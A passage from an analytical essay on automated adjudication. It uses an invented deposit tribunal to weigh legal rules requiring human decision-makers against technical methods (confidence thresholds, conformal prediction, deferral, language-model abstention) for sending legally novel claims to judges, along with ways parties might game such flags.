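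High-risk systems are allowed, but they carry duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and a person overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. The plainest statement about judges is in recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, which has no binding force of its own: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which applies to court systems, and 2 August 2028, which applies to AI built into regulated products.

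In Brazil, Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice issued in March 2025, forbids judges to use AI language models as an "autonomous instrument" for making judicial decisions without the judge's own guidance, checking and review. Briggs adds that courts should preferably use tools the judiciary provides, and that judges who use a private subscription instead are personally responsible for the whole decision and must take AI training. Briggs also notes that judges may choose whether to mention AI in the text of a ruling, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically.

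That record could help researchers study legal change, although Brazil did not design it for that. A researcher with access to it could compare rulings made with and without AI on the same question, and see whether the AI-assisted ones departed less often from earlier decisions. Researchers cannot make this comparison where judges do not have to record their use of AI.

In a December 2022 opinion on judicial AI, China's Supreme People's Court directed that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they bear the final responsibility. This is firmer than the European wording because it rules out lifting the ban on the ground that the software has improved. But the same opinion encourages tools that show judges similar past cases in order to make rulings more uniform, and these tools make it harder for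 a judge to decide differently from other judges.

Under California's code of judicial ethics, a judge likewise may not "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter". Judge Schwartz thinks this rule allows the contestable AI rulings that she proposes in the Daily Journal. Her proposal covers disputes about evidence-gathering between parties whose lawyers are of roughly equal ability, and a judge would decide the most serious sanctions from the start. Those limits would exclude most tenants and landlords arguing over a deposit.

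If rules like these governed the invented tribunal, a person would have to approve each of its 100,000 decisions a year. At five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, about a year's work for five people. The reviewers might catch miscalculated refunds and misread leases, but they would probably miss the change in attitudes to long grass, because no single lawn claim reveals it. None of these rules would require a reviewer who did notice the change to pass the question to someone able to change the rule. A right to a human decision-maker still matters a good deal to the losing party, for the accountability reasons Pasquale gives, but it protects legal development only by accident.

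### Keeping the rule itself

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, came closest to addressing legal change itself. In decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, it reviewed a data-protection bill that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the bill feared that agencies would surrender their rule-making power to self-learning software. The Conseil upheld the provision because it only allowed agencies to apply rules and criteria that the body in charge of the system had set in advance. It also ruled that an agency may not base a decision about an individual solely on algorithms "capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply" without that body's control and validation. The body must also be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

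The French limit reserves changes to the rules for humans. A French agency could let software decide every deposit claim from start to finish, as long as the software did not start treating chargers differently on its own. The German test instead depends on how much choice the law gives the official in the case at hand, and has little to do with where the software's rules come from.

The French decision leaves two gaps. First, it covers administrative decisions but not court judgments, for which French data-protection law has a separate, narrower restriction on the automated profiling of people's personalities. Second, the human who must approve a new rule is whoever runs the system, so an engineer and a manager at the agency could validate a change that no judge or legislator had considered, subject to challenge in court if someone found out. It is also uncertain how the test applies to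 a language model that an agency freezes before use. Such a model does not revise itself from one case to the next, but nobody wrote its rules down in advance, and explaining one of its decisions in detail may be impossible.

The Conseil was guarding against software that changes the rules when it should not. It did not have to consider software that correctly applies a rule after the reasons for it have gone. In France the agency could still rewrite the charger rule at any time, but the decision does not require anyone to look for claims that would justify a rewrite.

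## Can software tell that a case is legally new?

A novelty flag would have the software look for claims that might justify a new rule, which the French ruling does not require anyone to do. Researchers have several ways to build such a flag, and these are fairly good at finding cases that look unusual and cases that the software is likely to get wrong. But no test on legal data appears to have shown that any of them can reliably find cases in which the law itself leaves a question open.

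### Odd facts and open questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule in general language has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) repeats his best-known example, a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers toy cars, bicycles or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Software that compared new cases with earlier ones would probably flag the tank, because tanks are rare in parks. It might miss bicycles because they are common there, even though it is just as unclear whether the rule covers them.

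The same is true of deposit claims. If a tenant's pet llama eats the curtains, the facts are odd, but settled law decides the claim because the type of animal doesn't matter. A dispute about a repainted wall uses the same words as thousands of settled claims about paint, but it could depend on a point that no court has decided, such as whether repainting a wall in its original colour counts as damage. The open question about the car charger is easy to notice because the facts are also odd, but many open questions will be harder to notice.

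Machine-learning researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained or tested. *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen over time. In covariate shift, the cases change but the right answer for any given case stays the same, as would happen if many more tenants kept llamas. In concept drift, the right answer to the same case changes, as with the unmown lawns, and a flag based only on the claims cannot detect this. An open question fits neither description well, because it has no right answer until somebody with authority gives one.

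### Confidence and distance

The simplest flag uses the model's own confidence. The model reads a claim and gives each possible outcome a probability, for example 0.92 that the landlord may keep the money and 0.08 that the tenant gets it back. If the higher probability is above a threshold set by the tribunal, say 0.9, the system issues the decision. Otherwise it abstains and a human decides. Engineers measure coverage, the share of claims the system decides, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are reliable, lowers risk too.

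In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable language models' confidence is when they predict, from the facts of a case, which rights a state violated. They used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and compared 80 combinations of language model, training method and confidence measure on each of three versions of the task. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Confidence estimates improved when the researchers ran a model many times with random parts of it switched off and measured how much the answers varied, although this takes more computing. They also point out that the court often finalises its statement of facts only once it knows the outcome, so tests of this kind probably make the software look better than it is.

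Designers can instead train a model to abstain, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent gains come largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A threshold on a good model may therefore be hard to improve on.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify legally new cases, because it has several causes. If the photographs from the day the tenant moved in are blurred, the model may give each side about even odds. A human will have to look at the photographs, but no rule is in doubt. But the model might favor the landlord in the charger claim with 0.96 confidence, because it has learned from hundreds of claims about television brackets, which tenants usually lose.

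Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, tested whether models at least struggle where judges do. They collected the judges' votes in the same European cases and found that about 7 percent of 17,604 rulings on individual rights were not unanimous. Their model scored 69 out of 100 on unanimous rulings and 54 on split ones, and its confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy on the split ones. By one measure, split rulings were also harder for the model on average. Among the split rulings, however, that difficulty measure did not track how sharply the judges had divided. The test included only 112 split rulings, so it might have missed a weak connection.

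A model that matched the judges' doubts perfectly could still miss the cases that matter most to the law. Xu and colleagues found slightly less disagreement in the court's "key cases", which often raise new legal issues. Experts suggested to them that the court chooses its key cases after deciding them and prefers those on which its judges agreed.

Software can also flag a claim for being far from past claims, without using the model's answer. A language model turns each claim into a long list of numbers, which is its position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two ways to measure the distance. Engineers can group past claims by type, such as cleaning or unpaid rent, and measure how far the new claim is from each group. Or they can skip the groups and measure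 the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest past claim. The software flags the claim if the distance exceeds a set limit.

Software is much better at detecting texts about another subject than texts in a new category within the same subject. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) left one category out of a model's training and tested whether distance and confidence measures could identify items from it. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random new item as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 percent. No method scored above 80 percent.

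*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) shows how software can mistake something new for something familiar. It describes a program that was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then shown 6 to 9. The program scored 89 percent on the same scale, but it read one 8 as a 3, although the 8 lay closer to the 2s. Every new digit will lie near some digit the program already knows. The claims in a deposit tribunal all come from the same subject, so the claim about the charger would probably lie near those about television brackets.

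### Conformal prediction

A threshold of 0.9 does not by itself guarantee any level of accuracy, because a model may be right less often than its probabilities suggest. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the model's errors on past cases. Suppose the tribunal takes 999 old claims with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. For each claim, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. A result of 0.05 means the model gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.95, and a result of 0.8 means it gave only 0.2. The tribunal sorts the 999 results from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cutoff. For *n* old claims and a tolerated error rate α, the cutoff is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is 0.05, so the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

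Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, so the system keeps every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.4. If the model gives the landlord 0.9 and the tenant 0.1, one outcome remains and the machine decides. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both remain and a human decides. A stricter cutoff of 0.3 would require a probability of at least 0.7, so the second claim would have no outcome left. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) includes this empty set among the four possible results of a two-outcome forecast. An empty set could be a useful signal that a claim is new, since the claim fits neither kind of past case well.

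The method is attractive because it guarantees, however good or bad the model is, that the set will contain the correct outcome at least 95 percent of the time on average. The guarantee assumes that past and future claims are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would make no difference. If the old claims date from before tenants had chargers, the assumption fails for charger claims. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all claims. Among 100,000 claims a year, it allows up to 5,000 errors, which could include all 500 open claims.

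Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a version of the method on 1,000 European human-rights cases. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, but reports the weak results as well as the strong ones. The court had found a violation in about 90 percent of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right that often. Saka set the cutoffs on half the cases, tested them on the other half and repeated this over 200 random splits. With a target of 95 percent accuracy, the tuned system decided 14 percent of cases alone and got 96.8 percent of those right, so 0.5 percent of all cases received a wrong, unreviewed decision. The other 86 percent went to people, which in the invented tribunal would mean 86,000 claims a year.

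The system was least reliable on findings of no violation, which made up about one case in ten. The error rate for these cases exceeded the promised limit in 46 percent of the splits, because each split contained too few of them to set a dependable cutoff. Open questions in the invented tribunal are far rarer, at one in 200. Random splits mix earlier and later cases, so the test did not measure how well the cutoffs would work on a new kind of case. Saka's system also fills any empty set with the likelier outcome, which discards the signal that a novelty flag would need.

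### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes account of how well the human does as well as the machine. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) set out an early version. For each past claim the designers need the right answer, the machine's answer and the human's answer. Training then tries to reduce a single total:

total error = sum over all claims of [(1 − *s*) × machine's error + *s* × human's error]

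Here *s* is 1 if the system passes the claim to the human and 0 if it keeps it. The system adjusts both its answers and its choice of claims to pass on. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's own decisions. A deposit tribunal's system might keep claims about cleaning bills because it has learned that adjudicators misjudge them as often as it does, but pass on disputes about whether a signature is genuine.

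The formula needs a right answer for every claim, and an open question has none. A judge who decides about the charger has the authority to settle the point, but the formula gives that authority no value, and she is no more accurate than the software. Designers could add a reward for passing on claims that led to new rules, but somebody would first have to mark which past claims did.

Human reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models review as a queue, so the burden of sending one more case depends on how many are already waiting. The system it describes gets human feedback only on the cases it sends for review. A novelty flag trained this way would get no feedback on its misses. If it let a charger claim through, no human would see the claim, and the flag would let the next one through as well.

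### Asking a language model, or several

Language models are trained on a great deal of law, so a tribunal could ask one whether the courts have settled the point. The closest large test measures a related skill, recognising that the right legal authority is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from American judgments, each citing an earlier case. Demir hid what the earlier case decided, and the model had to choose it from five candidates. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct candidate with a similar one from another case. For every passage, the model could also answer that none of the candidates was right.

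When the right answer was missing from the options, six language models chose a wrong one in 38 to 86 percent of passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026 and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong option in 30 percent of passages when the right answer was missing, but it also rejected every option in 26 percent of the passages where the right answer was listed.

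Demir used mostly inexpensive models and ran the reasoning models at a low reasoning setting, so the strongest current models may do better. But more reasoning may not be enough, since Demir cites research in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. A likely cause is that developers grade models on accuracy, which rewards guessing over abstaining. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about statutes, found a similar trade-off in an older model, GPT-4o. When researchers withheld some of the relevant law, GPT-4o detected the gap in 72 percent of cases, but it also declined to answer 13 percent of questions when it had all the law it needed.

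Software can notice that an authority is missing more easily than it can recognise an open question. To call a point open, a model has to know what the courts have decided and see that their decisions allow more than one answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that language models tend to give only one reading of a contested term and present it as a fact about ordinary usage. The American judge Kevin Newsom, for example, used ChatGPT to test what "landscaping" means. Models may also miss that a settled point has been reopened. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) describes research in which they struggled to recognise that one decision had overruled another, even when the overruling was explicit.

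Disagreement between models might reveal a doubt. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six language models, only when a decision model gave the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of passages, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. A tribunal could also put the same claim to one model repeatedly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models on 500 hard questions, asking each one 20 times in identical words, and the models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win. A changing answer may be a useful sign that a question is open, provided the model answers settled questions consistently.

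Agreement among models is weaker evidence. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong answer. Models trained on many of the same texts may make the same mistakes, so all of them might treat a charger like a television bracket.

### Looking for leading decisions

The most direct test of whether software can spot a case that will shape the law comes from Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court publishes a small share of its rulings separately as leading decisions because they influence how courts interpret the law. Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *From Citations to Criticality*, trained models on about 75,000 rulings from 2002 to 2015 and tested them on 26,239 rulings from 2018 to 2022, of which 950 were leading decisions. One version used only the facts of each case, which is roughly what software would have to go on if it flagged claims as they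 arrived, and another used the court's legal reasoning.

The researchers scored each program by averaging its results on leading decisions and ordinary rulings, each out of 100. A program that labelled every ruling ordinary would score 49. The best model scored 58 when given the facts and 71 when given the reasoning. Almost any program does well on ordinary rulings because they are so common, so an average of 58 suggests a score of only about 20 on leading decisions. GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested on a smaller sample without extra training, scored 47.

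The judge's reasoning helped a good deal, but she writes it only after the case has reached her. The tribunal's software could write its own reasons as input for the flag, but if it had treated the charger as ordinary damage, its reasons would describe ordinary damage.

The Swiss result is an imperfect guide to how well software can identify legally new cases. Stern and colleagues concede that their labels are somewhat artificial, and a leading decision need not answer a new question. The models are also old, and a current one might do much better. The dataset is public, so a court considering such software could repeat the test cheaply. But every ruling in the dataset had already reached the country's highest court, and software used at first instance would have to find new cases among a much larger share of routine disputes.

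Any such model also becomes outdated. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained models to predict outcomes from Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions of 2008 to 2013, then tested them on decisions made after the full-scale invasion of 2022. They scored 11 to 27 points lower, out of 100, than on decisions from the earlier period. In the one model examined closely, predictions of dismissed claims worsened most, and martial law had created new grounds for dismissal. Retraining the general-purpose models on each period in date order recovered 16 to 19 points without losing what they had learned about the older law. A war is an extreme case. When training and test cases came from the same period, a simple program that weighed word frequencies outperformed all the models.

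If the tribunal never retrained its flag, more and more routine claims would look new, and humans would have to read them. If it retrained the flag on its own past decisions, charger claims would soon look familiar, even though only the software had ever decided them. The tribunal could avoid this by marking which past claims rest on a human ruling and measuring a new claim's distance only from those.

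### Finding 500 claims in 100,000

Suppose a flag works better than these tests suggest it would, catching 90 percent of the open claims and wrongly flagging only 5 percent of the rest. Of the tribunal's 500 open claims, it finds 450 and misses 50. Of the 99,500 routine claims, it sends 4,975 to human reviewers. The reviewers therefore receive 5,425 claims, of which about 8 percent raise an open question. That share is low mainly because there are 199 routine claims for every open one.

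If each flagged claim takes 20 minutes, the reviewers need about 1,800 hours a year, slightly more than one person's full-time work. The tribunal could afford that, and might then be tempted to make the flag more sensitive to catch more open claims. The table shows how much extra work this could create. The second row assumes a 20 percent rate of false alarms. The last two rows use the rates at which two models in Demir's test noticed a missing authority or wrongly reported one. They are only a rough guide because noticing an open question is a different task.

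| Flag | Open claims found | Open claims missed | Routine claims sent to humans | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 20% | 490 | 10 | 19,900 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates (62% and 4%) | 311 | 189 | 4,179 | 7% |
| Jev's rates (70% and 26%) | 350 | 150 | 26,069 | 1% |

In the second row, the tribunal finds 40 more open claims but also sends people almost 15,000 more routine ones, which adds about 125 hours of reading for each extra open claim. Demir's combined systems show the same pattern. If a wrong citation counts as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of all passages to a person.

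The figure of 500 open claims is an assumption, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on it. If 5,000 of the claims were open, the flag in the first row would be right almost half the time. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) points out that the evidence on how many cases are hard is thin and comes from appeal courts. Judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard, while economic models predict that many are, because parties should settle the easy ones. A cheap automated tribunal would probably attract many easy claims that people would otherwise settle or drop, so a smaller share would be open.

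For legal change, the number of questions the flag misses also matters more than the number of claims. Suppose the charger question comes up 40 times a year. If the flag's mistakes were random, it would almost certainly catch at least one of the 40, and a judge may need only one to make a rule. But the claims resemble one another, so a flag that misclassifies one charger as a television bracket will probably misclassify them all. The 50 missed claims could then include every claim on a few questions. The resemblance would also let the tribunal group similar flagged claims and have a reviewer read one or two from each group.

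Reviewers who find that eleven flags out of twelve are false may stop checking them carefully. False flags may also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that in criminal sentencing, women and people from racialised communities may trigger more abstentions because the training data under-represents them. In the deposit tribunal, tenants who write in imperfect English might have to wait for a human more often, even though their claims raise no new legal question.

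### Writing claims to trigger or avoid the flag

Parties have some control over a flag that depends on what they write. A tenant who expects a judge to be more sympathetic than the software can add a paragraph claiming that her case raises an unsettled point of law, and a free AI tool will draft it for her in seconds. A landlord with a weak case may do the same to delay the refund, hoping the tenant will settle for less. If 5,000 more routine claims triggered the flag this way, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 8 percent to about 4 percent, and the cases that do raise open questions would wait in a longer queue.

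Avoiding the flag is harder to notice and probably does more damage to the law. Suppose the software has been allowing deductions for chargers by a letting agent that manages thousands of flats. The agent has no reason to want a judge to look at those deductions. It can call the charger a "wall fitting" and bill the tenant for "making good the plaster", and its claim will look like any other claim about walls. An agent that files hundreds of claims can also learn which wording works, while a tenant may file one in ten years.

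Software's predictions may depend heavily on wording. When Saka compared ways of ranking the European cases by their likely outcome, a program that weighed only word frequencies did about as well as two leading language models. Parties can also influence a model with arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how easily AI-written arguments sway other models, using arguments of varying quality for each side of appeals on which at least one judge dissented. It cites earlier work suggesting that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, and open legal questions are more like the subjective kind. Xu and colleagues expect that applicants could exploit the patterns that make a court uncertain, but add that the court could use the same patterns to check its own consistency.

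The tribunal could make manipulation harder by basing the flag more on the lease, photographs and invoices than on the parties' descriptions. It could also run the flag on each side's account separately and send the claim to a human if either account triggered it. That would help against the letting agent if the tenant replied and mentioned the charger, but it would also make the flag easier to trigger on purpose. Keeping the flag's workings secret would make manipulation harder for both sides. But an agency bound by the French ruling would have to explain in detail how its system had handled a claim, probably including why the claim did or did not go to a human.

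In the letting agent's case, the tenant knows that the "wall fitting" is a car charger. If the software alone can flag a case, she cannot send the question to a judge.

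## Who besides the software should be able to send a case to a human?

Unlike the charger claim, a deduction for an unmown lawn is decided by a clear rule, so even software that identified novel cases perfectly would not flag it. Only someone who thinks the legally correct result is wrong would stop it.

In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026), who argues appeals in California, thinks cases like this show what judges are for. He lists six things people want from a judge and believes AI does well on five of them, including accuracy and fidelity to the law, but lacks the sixth, conscience. By conscience he means recognising that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and using the available legal tools to avoid it. Judges do this quietly, for instance by distinguishing an earlier case or finding an ambiguity in a statute.

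### Judges and models under the same rule

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. They independently varied the direction of a weak precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but the judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

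In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students in the experiment. They then tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

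Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, reused a more ordinary case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. Each judge had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges were told that they sat in Wyoming and others in South Dakota. One of these states picks the law by a fixed rule (the place of the accident) and the other by a looser standard (the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute). The experiment also varied which party deserved sympathy.

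Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the follow-up, says that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. Older or smaller models did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini at 79 and GPT-4.1 at 50. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The judges' 52 percent is poor evidence of conscience, since sympathy did not explain it and some of it was error. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. But some departures favoured plaintiffs. In Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper, many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap damages, and *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and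 Klerman, 2023) reports a tilt towards plaintiffs. If judges avoided the cap in real cases, defendants would appeal, and lawyers and legislators would learn of it, a signal they would not get from a tribunal that applied the cap perfectly.

Sympathy for a party is also different from doubt about a rule, since a judge can feel either without the other. The experiments therefore show that the models did not respond to one thing that might make a judge question a rule, but they do not directly test whether a model can tell that a rule is out of date.

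A judge can help change a rule without disobeying it. Cynthia Norton, who heads a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, said in an exchange she and Rapoport published in the American Bankruptcy Institute's journal in 2025 that if binding law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it." She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and she might urge the appeal court to reconsider. Open disobedience is riskier. Ehrlich recalls a Californian appeal judge, Anthony Kline, who refused in a 1997 dissent to follow a precedent of the state's supreme court and then faced disciplinary proceedings. In the car-accident experiment, Norton's approach would have counted as following the law, just as GPT-5's did, and the only difference would have been her footnote.

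Current evidence suggests that models will not write that footnote unprompted. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas humans balanced law and justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, a little more effect than prompting had on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal.

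A tribunal might be able to use that sharp separation by running each claim twice, once under the law and once under an instruction to decide what is fair, and issuing only the legal answer. The two answers might differ thousands of times a year, because losing tenants will often have a sad story, so a person would have to review the differences by type of claim and look for the types where they are common. If the fair answer on lawns was usually a full refund, that would be worth a judge's attention. But the model's idea of fairness comes from its training data, so a model trained before people changed their minds about long grass would give the same answer both times.

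Newer models may be less rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published this month, sorts wrong answers into those that apply a rule too rigidly and those that use discretion without a legal basis. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 91 percent of the time, and its errors were split almost evenly between the two kinds. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with public weights, was right 55 percent of the time, and two-thirds of its errors were unfounded discretion. With a tool for searching legal sources, it was right 80 percent of the time, but nearly all its remaining errors came from applying rules too rigidly. A deposit tribunal would certainly give its software the relevant law, so the software might also err mostly by being too rigid. And a benchmark with an answer key can test only whether a model uses discretion that somebody has already judged proper, not whether it would notice that a rule should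 change.

### Four ways out of automated tax assessment

Since 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess returns fully automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The Code provides four ways for a return to reach an official, and not all of them rely on software.

Taxpayers can send their own returns to an official. Section 150(7) requires the return to have a field for anything the taxpayer thinks needs an official's attention. Under section 155(4), an entry in that field is itself a reason for an official to deal with the return, so no one has to approve the taxpayer's reason first. The main income-tax form also tells people to use the field if they have knowingly relied on a reading of the law that differs from the tax administration's.

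The other three ways come from section 88(5), which governs the risk filters that tax offices use to decide which returns need checking. Officials must examine whatever the filter picks out. The system must also select "a sufficient number" of returns at random for a full check, and officials must be able to choose returns themselves. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the filter achieves its purpose, but they may not publish its details if doing so would endanger the lawful and even collection of tax.

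The risk filter is the closest to a novelty flag, but it is meant to find returns that may be wrong, so an honest return that raises an open legal question could easily pass it. The filter's secrecy also keeps taxpayers from finding out what it misses, which is one reason to have the other triggers.

The instruction about differing legal readings is the most useful part for legal change because it asks people to report a disagreement about the law, while most forms ask only for facts. Mainly people with tax advisers can do this, because you have to know the administration's view to know that you are departing from it. Few tenants would know the official view of the law. The landlord's letting agent might, but it would have no reason to report a disagreement unless the tribunal's rules required it to and penalised silence.

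The Code does not require tax offices to publish how many returns each trigger sends to an official. Without those counts it is hard to tell which trigger sends the most, and a deposit tribunal that copied the system should publish them from the start. An official who takes over a return decides only that return, though the taxpayer can object to the result and then sue.

### Objecting without a reason

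Germany's order-for-payment procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, resembles Estonia's and requires even less of a person who wants to leave it than the tax form does. A central court processes the creditor's application by computer without examining whether the creditor is entitled to the money, and section 692 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the order to state this. The debtor then has two weeks to object and need not give a reason. After an objection, the claim goes to an ordinary court if either side requests it, which the creditor can do in advance. If the debtor doesn't object, an enforcement order can follow. The debtor has two weeks to object to that order too, and this objection automatically sends the case to an ordinary court.

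Letting people send a case to a human by objecting suits those who know they have a grievance but not what the law says about it. A tenant in a dispute over a charger, for example, need not realise that no court has ruled on chargers. But some debtors object because they don't owe the money and others because they want more time, so objections, even at a high rate, would be weak evidence about the state of the law.

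The procedure also fails people who never object, such as the Estonian payday borrowers. Germany deals with part of this problem by excluding a whole category of loans. Under section 688, a lender cannot use the procedure for a consumer loan if the interest rate was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate when the parties signed. A court or legislature could similarly send all lawn deductions to humans for a year, but only if someone already had doubts about them.

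EU data-protection law gives people a related right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision in many cases that software decides alone. How much this would help legal change in the deposit tribunal depends on how many people would use it. Suppose the losing party asks for a human in one claim out of ten, and people with open claims are as likely to ask as anyone else. Humans would get 10,000 claims, about 50 of them open, and two people would need all year to read them at 20 minutes each. There is a 98 percent chance that these would include at least one of the year's 40 charger claims.

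If only one party in a hundred asked, the chance would fall to about one in three. A rate that low seems quite possible, because a tenant has to know that software made the decision, believe that a person might see it differently, and care enough about part of a £1,175 deposit to wait. People who are confident with forms will ask more often.

Showing the parties a draft decision might help. Ehrlich says one Californian appeal court already sends them a tentative opinion in every case and hears argument on it a month or two later. He expects courts to do the same with AI drafts and ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong. He also thinks lawyers will have to point out when a result looks correct but is unjust. Most deposit claims have no lawyers, so the draft would have to state in plain words which rule decided the claim, such as "We treat grass over 20 centimetres as neglect". A tenant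 shown only "deduction allowed: £90" would have nothing to argue with.

Requests are also worth counting. Changing norms may produce no outliers, as Crootof argues, but they should produce complaints. If the share of tenants objecting to lawn deductions rose from 5 to 25 percent over ten years, while objections to cleaning bills stayed level, the tribunal would have evidence of a change that no single claim could show. Tenants might stop objecting if they learned that they always lost, so a steady rate would not prove that they were content.

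### Reading one claim in a hundred

A random sample does not depend on anyone complaining or on the software's assessment of a claim, and neither party can write a claim to get into the sample or stay out of it. But a small sample catches few open claims. One percent of the invented tribunal's claims is 1,000 a year, which would include about five of the 500 open claims. In most years, chance would put that number anywhere between one and ten. Reading the sample would take about 330 hours, or 67 hours for each open claim found, compared with about four hours for each one found with the fairly good novelty flag imagined earlier.

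The charger question would have a one in three chance of appearing in any year's sample and nearly a nine in ten chance of appearing within five years, by which time the software would have decided about 200 charger claims. A question that comes up only once would have a 1 percent chance of being sampled.

Sampling is sometimes proposed as a check on the flag, but it is weak here too. The imagined flag missed 50 open claims among the 94,575 it did not send to humans. A 1 percent sample of those would contain half an open claim on average, and none in about three years out of five. Finding none would not be reassuring, because it would be consistent with as many as 300 misses.

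The sample works better for the lawns, where the problem lies in a large class of ordinary results. If 2,000 claims a year involved gardens, about 20 would be in the sample. Whether a reader noticed the problem would then depend on the question she had to answer. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code aims at lawful and even assessment, and a reader with that aim would check the 20 lawn deductions against the rule and pass them all. A reader who saw all 20 together and was asked whether she would be willing to defend the rule to the tenants might hesitate. The tribunal could also take 20 of the same 1,000 readings from each of 50 kinds of deduction, so that common cleaning disputes did not crowd out rare ones.

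### People who see the pattern

Of the German triggers, only an official's own choice can begin with a doubt about the rule instead of with a claim. A judge who had read about gardeners leaving their grass long could call in the next 50 lawn claims. But if software decided everything, she would no longer read leases or hear tenants talk about their gardens, so she would be less likely to have such doubts, and any she had would have to come from outside the tribunal.

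Some outside groups are well placed to refer cases to a human. A tenants' advice charity may see a dozen charger disputes in a year, while each tenant sees one. In British law, section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002 already lets designated consumer groups make a "super-complaint" that a feature of a market is harming consumers, and the competition authority must respond within 90 days. A deposit tribunal could similarly let named tenants' and landlords' associations nominate a question, and require a human judge to take a suitable claim or explain publicly why not.

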